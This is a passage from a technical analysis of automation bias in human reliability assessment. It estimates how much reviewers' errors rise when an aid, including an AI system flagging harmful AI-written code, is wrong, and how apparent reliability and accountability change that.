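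An experiment can find that people have a much higher error rate after wrong output than after right output, even without automation bias. This can happen when the aid made the mistakes itself, rather than the experimenters planting them, because the cases it gets wrong may also be harder for people. Strigini and colleagues make this point about the difference h2 − h1. Sorting cases by difficulty solves the problem only if no hidden differences in difficulty remain within each group.

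The comparison that isolates reliance uses the same cases with and without the aid:

| Comparison | What the difference in error rates reflects |
|---|---|
| Unaided reviewers, on cases the aid gets wrong and cases it gets right | Shared difficulty |
| Cases the aid gets wrong, reviewed with and without it | Reliance |
| Aided reviewers, after wrong output and after right output | Both, plus the help that right output gives |

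The court-filing experiment comes close to the comparison in the middle row. On the decisions the assistant got wrong, students without it did only slightly better than students who had it, so relying on it seems to have caused few errors beyond those due to the difficulty of the cases.

When experimenters choose at random which cases receive wrong output, easy cases are as likely as hard ones to be affected, so the results measure reliance without the effect of shared difficulty. To apply such a result to a real aid, an analyst should set N to the unaided error rate on the cases that aid gets wrong, not the average over all cases. If s is 0.15, as in the electrocardiogram study, h2 would be 0.36 when N is the mammography readers' average miss rate of 0.25, and 0.53 when N is their miss rate of 0.45 on the cancers the computer misses.

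### Choosing one representation for each effect

It is better to measure h2 directly if the data come from the aid's real errors and a similar mix of cases, because the measurement then includes both reliance and shared difficulty, and the analyst does not have to separate them. This may also be the only practical choice for AI-written code, since the same code does not exist without the AI. An analyst who has no measurement but can judge how independently the reviewer works can fall back on a THERP level. For rare errors, a THERP level is more suitable than a multiplier if the reviewer's usual accuracy depends on checking evidence that the aid may discourage her from checking.

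Multipliers remain useful for conditions, such as fatigue, that would cause errors even without the aid. They are also useful when an analyst has a reliable unaided error rate for the same cases and an experiment whose unaided error rate is similar.

Applying both a multiplier and a dependence level for the same reliance counts that reliance twice. With a base probability of 0.01, low dependence gives 0.06, but an analyst who had already multiplied the 0.01 by five for automation bias would get 0.10. At high dependence the mistake barely changes the result (0.525 instead of 0.505), so a plausible result does not show that the calculation is sound.

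Whaley and Kelly offer a workable rule for SPAR-H, which is to add a dependence correction only for influences that the performance-shaping factors do not already cover. Stress, complexity and lack of time are among SPAR-H's factors, so they need no correction. They list cognitive biases among the influences that do justify a correction, so automation bias would be handled in the dependence step and its multiplier would stay at 1. The correction should apply only to the branch of the event tree in which the aid is wrong.

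## Making the multiplier depend on how reliable the aid appears

A reviewer who has just caught an AI system in a serious mistake will probably read its next answer more carefully than one who has never seen it fail. How reliable a reviewer believes the aid to be (its apparent reliability) affects what she does when its output is wrong. The size of automation bias should therefore depend on apparent reliability, whether an analyst represents the bias by a multiplier, the share s or a dependence level. The aid's actual reliability determines how often the reviewer faces wrong output, so it belongs in q, the aid's failure probability.

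### Where the reviewer's belief comes from

A reviewer's belief about the aid's reliability can come from *stated reliability*, what a supplier or manager tells her, and from *experienced reliability*, the aid's success rate in her own cases as far as she can tell. Either can be wrong. In the earlier table of 1,000 cases, the aid was right 95% of the time, and the reviewer rejected 54 of its outputs, 19 of them wrongly. If nobody corrects her, she will conclude that the aid is right 94.6% of the time, because the 19 correct outputs she rejected nearly cancel out the 15 errors she missed.

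Suppose she then checks less, so that she rejects only 5 correct outputs but catches only 20 of the 50 wrong ones. The aid now seems 97.5% reliable although it hasn't improved, which gives her even less reason to check. Reviewers can also underestimate an aid. In the flight experiment, students estimated that a 94% reliable monitor was 81% reliable. An analyst should therefore ask reviewers how reliable they think the aid is instead of assuming that they know its test results.

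### Stated reliability with all the evidence in view

Skitka varied stated reliability in three scenario studies. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in one engine, the gauges showed that the other was failing, and the students had to decide which engine to shut down. Each student made 18 choices, in which the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges varied independently among 50%, 80% and 90% (some passages of the report give the top level as 99%), and the nearest airport was either close or far.

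The students generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. The distance to the airport made no difference. But in the flight experiment, students who knew that their gauges were always right still followed 65% of the monitor's wrong directives, probably without looking at the gauges. Apparent reliability can therefore matter both when the reviewer decides whether to look at other evidence and when she decides which evidence to believe.

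At the second point, following the aid may be reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose the aid answers a yes-or-no question correctly 99% of the time and the reviewer 90%, and their mistakes are independent. Only the aid is right in 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9% of cases, and only the reviewer is right in 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9%, so the aid is right in 11 out of 12 disagreements. A reviewer who knows these figures and has no further evidence should always follow the aid, so h2 (her error probability when the aid is wrong) equals 1 even if she isn't careless.

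The other two scenario studies found that, besides reliability, the action a source called for influenced whether people followed it. Sixty-one students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor where either the computer or the gauges called for a shutdown and the other source showed nothing wrong. Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did, so students followed the computer 68% of the time in the first case and 31% in the second. The preference for shutting down was stronger when an overheating reactor would endanger the public.

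In the third scenario, 69 students decided whether to stop a car that might have engine trouble. They tended to stop if the neighbourhood was safe, even when the less reliable source recommended it. An aid that raises an alarm may therefore influence people more than an equally reliable aid that reports no problem. This is another reason to estimate commission and omission errors separately.

### Describing the same aid in different ways

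Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, changed only the description of the aid. In their first experiment, 175 university students classified images of fictional tissue samples according to whether dark or light cells predominated. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy.

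| Description of the AI | Errors when the AI was wrong | AI error rate that participants estimated afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% wrong | 13% | 27% |
| 80% correct | 20% | 35% |
| No figure | 29% | 22% |

Vicente and Matute's data don't establish their conclusion that stressing the AI's errors protected people better than stressing its accuracy. The difference between the two wordings is 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −5 to 19 based on the published spreads. The only clear difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no figure, in the second half of the trials with AI. The earlier studies they cite disagree about whether the wording matters. Kim and Song found that people trusted an AI less when they saw a figure with either wording than when they saw none, while Lacson and colleagues found that the wording affected how much people used a diagnostic aid.

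Participants' beliefs about the AI's error rate don't fit a simple rule either. Those who read "80% correct" gave a higher estimate than those who read "20% wrong", yet followed the AI's wrong advice at least as often. The group given no figure made the most errors, even though its estimate was roughly right and the closest to the true rate of 16.7%.

The next two experiments tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The AI now failed on samples with 60% dark cells. In the second experiment, with 198 people, the error rate on these samples was 17% for those who read the warning and about 30% for those who did not. In the third, with 243 people, the rates were 32% and 35%, a difference that chance could explain. A warning may help, but an analyst should not assume that it will reduce errors by a particular amount.

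The third experiment also had a group that worked without AI. It made errors on only 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong, so the risk ratio was about 8 with the warning and 9 without it. Samples of the kind used in the first experiment were harder, and the unaided group got 13% of them wrong. The "20% wrong" group had the same error rate, so it may have shown no automation bias, although the two groups come from different experiments.

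When the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it without a warning still made errors on 24% of the samples it used to get wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. Measuring the base probability by taking the aid away from current users would therefore understate the multiplier here. Dividing 35% by 24% gives a multiplier of 1.5, whereas the comparison with people who had never used the AI gives 9.

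### How one failure changes reliance

People also learn about an aid by using it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 88 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid proposed a diagnosis and carried out the repair if the student confirmed it. Students could check each diagnosis against the system's readings. A wrong repair left a warning light red, so they soon found out if the aid's diagnosis had been wrong.

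The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. For half of the students, it had also given a wrong diagnosis at the very beginning. The table shows how many followed the wrong diagnosis at the end:

| Earlier failure | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

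Students who had not seen the aid fail were 4.5 times as likely to follow the wrong diagnosis as those who had (odds ratio 5.4). Each student made only one such decision, so clustering is not a problem. However, the counts are small, and the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1 to 20. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference.

Manzey and colleagues also found that students' self-reported trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from a single early failure, and even then it stayed below that of students who had not seen one. Their checking did not decline as trust recovered. They continued to look at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the other students. Someone relying on a trust questionnaire could therefore conclude that a failure's effect has worn off when it still influences behaviour.

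Records of what people check can mislead an analyst too, because a log showing that a reviewer opened every file is weak evidence that she would have noticed a flaw. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, 5 had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of these 5 could not correctly report what they had seen, and 3 of the 4 remembered a normal gas flow when the display had shown a much lower one. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had also opened all the necessary readings. They spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down.

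People seem to stay alert if the aid fails often enough. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people did several tasks in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored for engine faults. They detected about 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability alternated between high and low, but only about 33% when its reliability was constant. The miss rates of 18% and 67% give a risk ratio of 3.7. The difference disappeared when monitoring was their only task, so the ratio may be too large for a reviewer who can give the aid's output her full attention.

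### Whether the bias keeps rising

The simplest assumption is that automation bias grows steadily as an aid appears more reliable. Bailey and Scerbo's 2007 experiments support this to some extent. They used systems with reliabilities of up to 99.7%, and people monitored the more reliable systems less effectively.

Manzey and colleagues' results fit it less well. Among students who had seen no failure, 27% followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones and 14% after 20. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the rate rose with more correct diagnoses. In earlier studies they describe, which also used a simulated life-support system, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, so other conditions must matter a great deal.

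Alternatively, reliability may matter mainly because it determines whether a reviewer has ever seen the aid fail. If an aid fails once in 10 uses, practically every reviewer has seen a failure after 100 uses. If it fails once in 100, about 37% have not, and if it fails once in 1,000, about 90% have not. Suppose that reviewers notice every failure they encounter, and that error rates are 20% for those who have not seen a failure and 5% for those who have, as in the capsule experiment. The average h2 after 100 uses is then about 5% for an aid that fails once in 10 uses, 10% for one that fails once in 100 and 19% for one that fails once in 1,000. For even more reliable aids it approaches 20%, because almost no reviewer has seen a failure.

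The assumption that people notice failures is a strong one. In the first tissue experiment, participants without a figure made more errors in the second half of the AI-assisted trials than in the first, even though the AI had already been wrong several times. They got no signal when it was wrong, whereas the capsule had a red light. Hidden failures, such as most flaws in approved code, may barely lower apparent reliability.

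### A table of levels

An analyst who knows roughly what reviewers have heard about the aid and experienced with it, but hasn't measured their beliefs, needs only a few levels of apparent reliability. This table gives an odds multiplier and a share s for each level, and the last two columns apply them to a base probability of 0.01.

| What the reviewer knows about the aid | Odds multiplier | Share s | h2 from the multiplier | h2 from s |
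|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| She has discovered a serious failure | 2.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| She has read a warning about errors | 5 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Neither of these | 13 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| It has a long record without a known failure | 22 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

The "neither" row uses data from people who used the AI without a warning in the third tissue experiment, and the warning row uses data from people who read a warning in the second tissue experiment. The failure row uses 13 divided by 5.4, the odds ratio from the capsule experiment. Its s is 5%, the share of students who followed a second wrong diagnosis, which is correct only if nobody would have made the same wrong diagnosis unaided.

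No experiment here measured the effect of a long record, so the last row is a judgement. It uses the flight experiment's values, which come from students who had used their monitor for about an hour. The warning row is also uncertain, because the same warning in the third experiment would give a multiplier of 11. Moving between adjacent rows is a reasonable sensitivity test. None of the rows accounts for whether the reviewer has to justify her decisions.

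### A curve for believed reliability

An organisation that has asked its reviewers how often they think the aid is right can use a curve instead. A *logistic curve* is S-shaped, with a floor and a ceiling. The floor here is an odds multiplier of 1, and the ceiling is 22, the flight experiment's odds ratio. If R is the believed reliability in per cent, the odds multiplier M is

M = 1 + 21 / (1 + e^((80 − R)/3))

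The 80 and the 3 come from fitting the curve to the four groups that used AI in the second and third tissue experiments. The odds ratios compare each group with the unaided error rate of 4%:

| Group | Believed reliability | Errors when the AI was wrong | Odds ratio | Curve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Second experiment, warning | 75.6% | 17% | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Second experiment, no warning | 79.5% | 30% | 10.0 | 10.6 |
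| Third experiment, warning | 80.0% | 32% | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Third experiment, no warning | 80.7% | 35% | 12.9 | 12.7 |

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because two adjustable numbers can easily match four points, three of which are close together. The researchers asked about reliability after the task, and only of people who had noticed an error, so the true average ratings are probably higher. People who followed wrong advice may also have noticed fewer errors, in which case their behaviour shaped their belief about the aid's reliability instead of the other way round.

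The first tissue experiment can test the curve because its data were not used in the fit. Given the experiment's unaided error rate of 13%, the curve predicts error rates of 15%, 29% and 54% for groups that believed the AI was right 65%, 73% and 78% of the time. The observed rates were 20%, 13% and 29%, which is about half the predicted rate for the second and third groups.

Any value for a believed reliability below 76% or above 81% is an extrapolation. Most people who rely on an AI system at work presumably think it is right more than 81% of the time, where the assumed ceiling largely determines the result. At a believed reliability of 95%, the curve gives a multiplier of 21.9 and, with a base probability of 0.01, an h2 of 0.18. With a ceiling of 65, the odds ratio for false alerts in simple prescribing cases, h2 would be about 0.40. An analyst should calculate both and treat the curve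 as a way to state the assumption explicitly, not as a measurement.

### When a more reliable aid lets fewer errors through

If people come to trust an aid more when it hasn't improved, as they might after a persuasive sales presentation, more errors get through. With a base probability of 0.01, moving from the warning row of the table to the long-record row raises h2 from 0.05 to 0.18, so reviewers approve 3.6 times as many wrong outputs.

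When the aid itself improves, the outcome depends on how much. Suppose that reviewers have read a warning about an aid that is wrong 10% of the time. The organisation replaces it with a better one, and after a long period without a known failure the reviewers come to trust it. These are the wrong outputs they would approve per 1,000:

| Aid | Reviewer's belief | Approved, using the odds multiplier | Approved, using s |
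|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong 10% of the time | Has read a warning | 4.8 | 14.9 |
| Wrong 5% of the time | Long record | 9.1 | 19.8 |
| Wrong 2% of the time | Long record | 3.6 | 7.9 |

The aid's failure probability has to fall by a factor of more than 3.8 to compensate for the larger multiplier, or more than 2.7 if the analyst uses s. Halving the aid's errors therefore makes matters worse here, while cutting them to a fifth improves them.

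The curve gives a similar result for reviewers who know exactly how reliable their aid is:

| Actual and believed reliability | Odds multiplier | h2 | Wrong outputs approved per 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 75% (extrapolated) | 4.3 | 0.04 | 10.5 |
| 80% | 11.5 | 0.10 | 20.8 |
| 85% (extrapolated) | 18.7 | 0.16 | 23.8 |
| 90% (extrapolated) | 21.3 | 0.18 | 17.7 |
| 95% (extrapolated) | 21.9 | 0.18 | 9.0 |
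| 99% (extrapolated) | 22.0 | 0.18 | 1.8 |

On these figures, an aid that is right 85% of the time is the most dangerous, because reviewers already trust it almost as much as they would trust a better one. Once their trust levels off, further improvement in the aid reduces the number of errors they approve. The peak would move if the curve were less steep, and there might be no peak if belief had little effect on h2.

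Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of 20 studies of automated diagnosis found that people using aids less than about 70% reliable did worse than people with no aid. That threshold is an average over different tasks. For the prescribing alerts, the threshold from the earlier inequality is about 41% for unsafe medicines and 96% for safe ones, so an aid that is right 80% of the time could improve decisions about unsafe medicines but worsen decisions about safe ones.

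## Adjusting for the reviewer's accountability

The levels of apparent reliability leave out whether the reviewer has to answer for her decisions. Two reviewers who trust an AI system equally may still check its work differently if one of them has to explain her approvals to a colleague the next morning. An analyst can represent this with a second odds multiplier, A, alongside the multiplier M for automation bias:

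odds of h2 = base odds × M × A

A is below 1 if accountability makes the reviewer less likely to err when the aid is wrong, and above 1 if it makes her more likely to. M is 13 for a reviewer who has neither read a warning about the aid nor discovered a serious failure. With that M and a base probability of 0.01, her error probability h2 is 0.12. An A of 0.5 would lower it to 0.06, and an A of 2 would raise it to 0.21.

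### What the reviewer has to answer for

Wilkins (2019) distinguishes accountability from responsibility in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. A responsibility is an obligation that someone sets in advance, while accountability is a readiness to explain one's actions to others. A code reviewer may be responsible for security under her job description but never have to explain an approval.

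*Outcome accountability* means answering for whether a decision was right, and *process accountability* means answering for how one reached it. A reviewer can also be accountable for other goals, such as how many changes she reviews in a day, which gives her a reason to check less.

Outcome accountability depends on someone finding the errors. Suppose 2% of an AI system's code changes have a serious flaw, a reviewer misses 30% of those flaws, and one in ten of the missed flaws is discovered within a year. She will have to answer for about one in every 1,700 changes she reviews. Process accountability can apply to any decision, including a correct approval of a change she never read.

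Accountability can also be *imposed*, when someone tells the reviewer she will have to justify herself, or *internalised*, when she feels answerable whether or not anyone asks. An organisation directly controls only imposed accountability.

### Students who erred less and pilots who did not

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested the effect of imposed accountability in simulated flights. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes how participants had to justify their strategies and outcomes. Accountability reduced both omission and commission errors and improved overall performance. Errors fell among participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, so the effect depends on what people are accountable for.

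Among professional pilots, by contrast, imposed accountability had no significant effect on performance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and made only some of them accountable. When the researchers regrouped the pilots by how accountable they reported feeling, those who felt accountable had checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

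That second comparison doesn't show that feeling accountable prevents errors, because the researchers did not determine which pilots felt accountable. Careful pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments. Suppose half of all pilots are careful and err 20% of the time, while the other half err 50% of the time, whether or not they feel accountable. If 80% of the careful pilots and 30% of the others say they felt accountable, those who say so will have an error rate of 28% and the rest 43%. The odds ratio is about 0.5, even though the feeling has no effect in this example. Pilots who report their feelings after the flight may also judge how accountable they felt by how much checking they remember doing.

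Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) give a more favourable impression in an earlier summary, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. They report that in parallel experiments with students and pilots, participants who perceived themselves as accountable verified more and made fewer errors. They do not report how the groups assigned to be accountable performed. The student experiment may be the one published in 2000, in which case the two reports are not independent evidence.

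The first flight experiment has a similar correlation. Skitka asked the 39 students with the monitor whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This fits the social explanation of automation bias, but students who had followed the monitor could also have described their behaviour this way.

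The students and the pilots may have differed because they started with different levels of accountability. A student who takes part for course credit has little until an experimenter imposes it, whereas an airline pilot already answers to an employer and a regulator, so an experimenter's request may add very little. If so, the effect of a new accountability rule depends on how much accountability reviewers already have, and for many professionals A could be close to 1.

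### Accountability with a less reliable aid

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, varied both accountability and reliability. Fifty-two undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

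This is direct evidence that the two conditions interact, at least when the measure is total errors. It does not follow that A should change with the aid's reliability. Suppose that students err on 5% of cases when the aid is right (h1) and 45% when it is wrong (h2), whichever aid they have. The formula for total error gives

60% reliable: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.21

80% reliable: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.13

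If accountability lowers h2 to 10% for both aids, the totals become 0.07 and 0.06, which nearly closes the gap. Accountability had the same effect on h2 in both cases, but it reduced the total more with the worse aid because that aid was wrong twice as often. An analyst can therefore use one value of A for both aids and let the aid's failure probability q account for the difference between them.

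The experiment was also small. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 13 students, too few to rule out a remaining difference. Because both aids were wrong so often, accountable students had many chances to learn that checking was useful.

### When accountability favours the AI's answer

People who expect to justify a decision can prepare by examining the evidence more thoroughly or by choosing the answer that will be easiest to defend. In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock found both responses, according to Wilkins. People who expected to justify their views to someone with a different position either thought about the issue in a more complex way or shifted their view. A 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which Wilkins also cites, found that accountability generally helped most when people learned of it before they decided and did not know the audience.

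Most reviewers do know their audience. *The social context of accountability* reports an experiment in which 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on their justifications, some expected a reward for accurate ratings, and half knew that a supervisor had rated the interviewer negatively. Raters who were accountable and knew the supervisor's view gave less favourable ratings, and the overall level of their ratings was less accurate. A reviewer whose manager has championed an AI system could similarly lean towards accepting its answers, which would make A greater than 1.

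The effect of accountability also depends on the person's role and the evidence. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of marketing decision-makers, accountable creative staff gave research less weight than those who were not accountable. Accountable participants also relied more on their own judgement when the research gave little information about the problem. An accountable reviewer who can tell that an AI's answer is weak might likewise discount it, but a fluent wrong answer is dangerous because it looks informative.

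Legal liability could push a reviewer either way, depending on which mistake costs her more. Suppose she can only accept or reject the AI's answer, and that after looking at the case she thinks it is right with probability r. Let F be the penalty for wrongly accepting it and O the penalty for wrongly rejecting it. Accepting carries the lower expected penalty when

r > F / (F + O)

If the penalties for wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an AI's answer are equal, a reviewer should accept the answer when it is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty for a wrong rejection is four times as large, she protects herself by accepting any answer she thinks has more than a 20% chance of being right, even one she thinks is 70% likely to be wrong. Liability would have this effect if a court or an employer treated following the AI as reasonable care but required a special defence for departing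 from it.

Reversing the penalties raises the threshold to 0.8, so the reviewer lets fewer errors through but rejects more sound work. In the earlier table of 1,000 cases, q was 0.05, h1 was 0.02 and h2 was 0.30, for a total error probability of 0.034. Setting A to 0.5 would lower h2 to 0.18. If it also made her reject 3% of right answers instead of 2%, the total would rise to 0.037, even though the rate of approved wrong outputs would fall from 0.015 to 0.009. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse an approved error is than an unnecessary rejection.

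Holding reviewers accountable does little to improve their oversight if they have no means of checking the computer's output. Cummings describes operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system in the Iraq war, who were insufficiently trained, had displays that were often wrong and had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The prospect of an inquiry would not have given the operators more time. Cummings also fears that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people from the consequences of their actions, so that they feel less accountable even if the rules hold them to account.

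### Odds multipliers from the available results

The closest thing to a measured value for weak accountability comes from the experiment with one- and two-person crews. Skitka told some crews that they could verify the monitor's directives and others that they must. Nobody was going to ask afterwards whether they had, so the second instruction resembles a workplace rule that requires checking but that nobody enforces. The crews followed 64% and 55% of the wrong directives, which gives

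A = (0.55/0.45) / (0.64/0.36) ≈ 0.69

Each group had 32 crews, and the standard deviations were 1.61 and 2.12 errors out of six. The 95% interval based on this spread between crews, which accounts for repeated decisions by the same people, runs from 0.37 to 1.3, so an unenforced duty to check may help somewhat or not at all.

In the same experiment, training about omission and commission errors gave an odds ratio of 0.43 for commission errors, with an interval of 0.24 to 0.76. This is an effect of training rather than accountability, but it indicates how far an intervention can reduce commission errors when the aid and the task stay the same. None of the instructions affected omission errors, so a value of A for one kind of error may not hold for the other.

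The base probability may already include the effect of accountability. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, incentives with feedback multiplied the odds of an error by 0.53 when the chatbot was faulty, but by 0.41 when people worked alone. An analyst who took the base probability from the group with incentives and M from the group without them would need an A of 0.53/0.41, or about 1.3, to get the right answer. An A below 1 would count the motivation twice, as it would if the base probability came from a workplace where reviewers already have to justify their decisions. An A below 1 is appropriate only if accountability is stronger in the workplace being assessed than in the sources of the other numbers, taken together.

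### Levels that an assessor can verify

A policy document that calls reviewers "fully accountable" is poor evidence that they are held accountable in practice, so the levels below are based on things an assessor can look for. The last column again uses a base probability of 0.01 and an M of 13.

| Level | What the assessor finds | A | Plausible range | h2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adverse | Reviewers answer mainly for speed, or for disagreeing with the AI | 1.5 | 1 to 3 | 0.16 |
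| None | No record shows who approved what | 1 | reference level | 0.12 |
| Nominal | Reviewers sign, but nobody examines their decisions | 1 | 0.4 to 1.3 | 0.12 |
| Outcome | Someone traces discovered errors to the reviewer and asks her about them | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.10 |
| Examined justification | Someone regularly questions her about the evidence behind a sample of decisions, including correct ones | 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.06 |

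Only the range for the nominal level comes from measured error rates, and those are for an instruction to verify rather than a signature. Its central value is 1 instead of 0.69 because the measured difference could be due to chance, and because reviewers may take a signature less seriously once they learn that nobody reads it. The values for the outcome level and for examined justification are judgements. The student experiment of 2000 supports a value below 1 for both, but both ranges extend to 1 because of the pilot experiment. An analyst who has the error counts for each condition of the 2000 experiment should use them to calculate the odds ratio and replace the judged value with it. The adverse level is based on the performance raters and the reasoning about penalties, neither of which gives a number.

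An analyst who uses the share s can multiply its odds by A. An M of 13 corresponds to an s of 0.32. An A of 0.5 reduces that s to 0.19, which lowers h2 from 0.33 to 0.20. The choice between the odds multiplier and s therefore still matters more than the choice between adjacent levels of accountability.

To confirm the highest level, an assessor could ask for records of past examinations and compare how many there were with the number of decisions. A reviewer who approves 50 changes a day makes about 1,000 decisions a month. If an examiner discusses five of them with her, each decision has a 0.5% chance of coming up, and she will know this from experience. The assessor should also find out whether the examiner gives an opinion before hearing the reviewer's reasons, since the raters who knew their supervisor's view moved towards it. For omission errors, the examiner has to ask what the reviewer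 checked where the AI reported no problem.

Interviews with the reviewers are less useful. *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability made people more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate. A reviewer who has prepared a good justification may sound more confident without having caught more errors.

### How long the effect lasts

Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last when people work with automation, because most of the experiments were short. In earlier experiments the researcher was also present as an authority figure, but managers are seldom present while someone reviews an AI's work. Wilkins removed the authority figure in an experiment with 40 people who played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data.

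The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in both players' scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. So behaviour can change without a change in reported accountability, which is another reason to be cautious about the pilots' reports. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) appears to report the same experiment. The experiment gives no value for A, because sharing more with a partner is different from catching the partner's mistakes. The comparison group may also have made less effort than ordinary unaccountable workers, who usually assume that their work matters.

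Evidence from forecasting suggests that accountability can work for much longer than an hour. In a ten-month tournament with more than a thousand participants, organisers randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of accountability. Accountable forecasters did better than the others, and those who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, by a margin that grew over time. But forecasters eventually find out whether they were right. A reviewer who never hears about the flaws she missed cannot learn from them, so holding her accountable for her accuracy may well help her less.

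If the effect fades, a value from a short experiment is too optimistic for a year of work. Suppose that examined justification has an A of 0.5 for two months and then, as the examinations become a routine, an A of 1. The average h2 over the year is

(2 × 0.062 + 10 × 0.116) / 12 ≈ 0.107

compared with 0.116 for no accountability at all. An organisation that claims the lower error probability for the whole year therefore needs evidence from reviewers who have worked under the arrangement for many months.

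## A full calculation for a reviewer of AI-written code

Suppose that an AI agent writes code changes for a company, a second AI system flags the ones it considers harmful, and a reviewer decides which to approve. The second system is the aid. A harmful change might, for example, let one customer read another's files. The calculation starts from three assumptions:

- A reviewer without the aid would miss 10% of harmful changes (h0 = 0.10).
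- The aid fails to flag 5% of harmful changes (q = 0.05).
- The reviewer dismisses 2% of correct flags and approves the change anyway (h1 = 0.02).

All three probabilities apply only to harmful changes, so false flags on sound changes have no term of their own.

### The total with fixed values

If the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the aid's, she would miss 10% of the harmful changes that the aid misses, and the total miss probability would be

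0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.024

Automation bias raises the 0.10 in the second term, which is h2, her miss probability when the aid has missed the change. An odds ratio of 1.44, from the rounded error rates in the electrocardiogram study, raises it to 0.14. The flight experiment's odds ratio of 22 raises it to 0.71:

| Assumption | h2 | Total miss probability | Approved per 1,000 harmful changes |
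|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No aid | – | 0.100 | 100 |
| Aid, independent mistakes | 0.10 | 0.024 | 24 |
| Aid, odds ratio of 1.44 | 0.14 | 0.026 | 26 |
| Aid, odds ratio of 22 | 0.71 | 0.054 | 54 |

The aid helps in every row, but a company that assumed independence could underestimate the harmful changes it approves by a factor of up to 2.3. The higher odds ratio comes from the flight study, where the aid's failure was more like the one considered here. The flight monitor failed to announce events, while the electrocardiogram software gave wrong answers. However, the flight task was much less like code review than the electrocardiogram task was.

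The calculation can also use the share s, the proportion of otherwise right decisions that the aid's failure makes wrong, instead of the odds ratio. The totals are then 0.031 for the electrocardiogram study and 0.042 for the flight experiment.

The earlier inequality gives the aid's highest acceptable miss rate. At the odds ratio of 22, it is

(0.10 − 0.02) / (0.71 − 0.02) ≈ 0.12

If the aid misses more than about 12% of harmful changes, the reviewer does worse with it than without it. At the odds ratio of 1.44, this threshold is 68%.

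Automation bias can't make this aid worse than having no aid. Even a reviewer who missed every harmful change that the aid missed would have a total of 0.019 + 0.05 = 0.069, which is below the 0.10 without the aid. As long as the three assumptions hold, the company can therefore argue, without estimating the bias, that the aid reduces the number of harmful changes approved. It needs the odds ratio only to estimate how many would be approved with the aid.

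### Adding accountability and apparent reliability

Suppose someone regularly questions the reviewer about the evidence behind a sample of her decisions. If we assume an accountability factor of 0.5, which halves the odds, h2 falls from 0.71 to 0.55 and the total falls from 0.054 to about 0.047.

This leaves h1 unchanged, although a reviewer who expects questions may also hesitate to dismiss a flag. If accountability also halved the odds of dismissing a flag, the total would fall to 0.037. The second improvement is slightly larger than the first because the aid flags 95% of harmful changes, so even a small chance of dismissing a correct flag affects the total.

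The multiplier of 22 was for a reviewer whose aid has a long record without a known failure. For a reviewer who is new to the aid and has read no warning about it, the multiplier was 13. If she has the same accountability, her h2 is 0.42 and the total is 0.040. The total would rise to 0.047 as she came to trust the aid, even if the aid didn't change.

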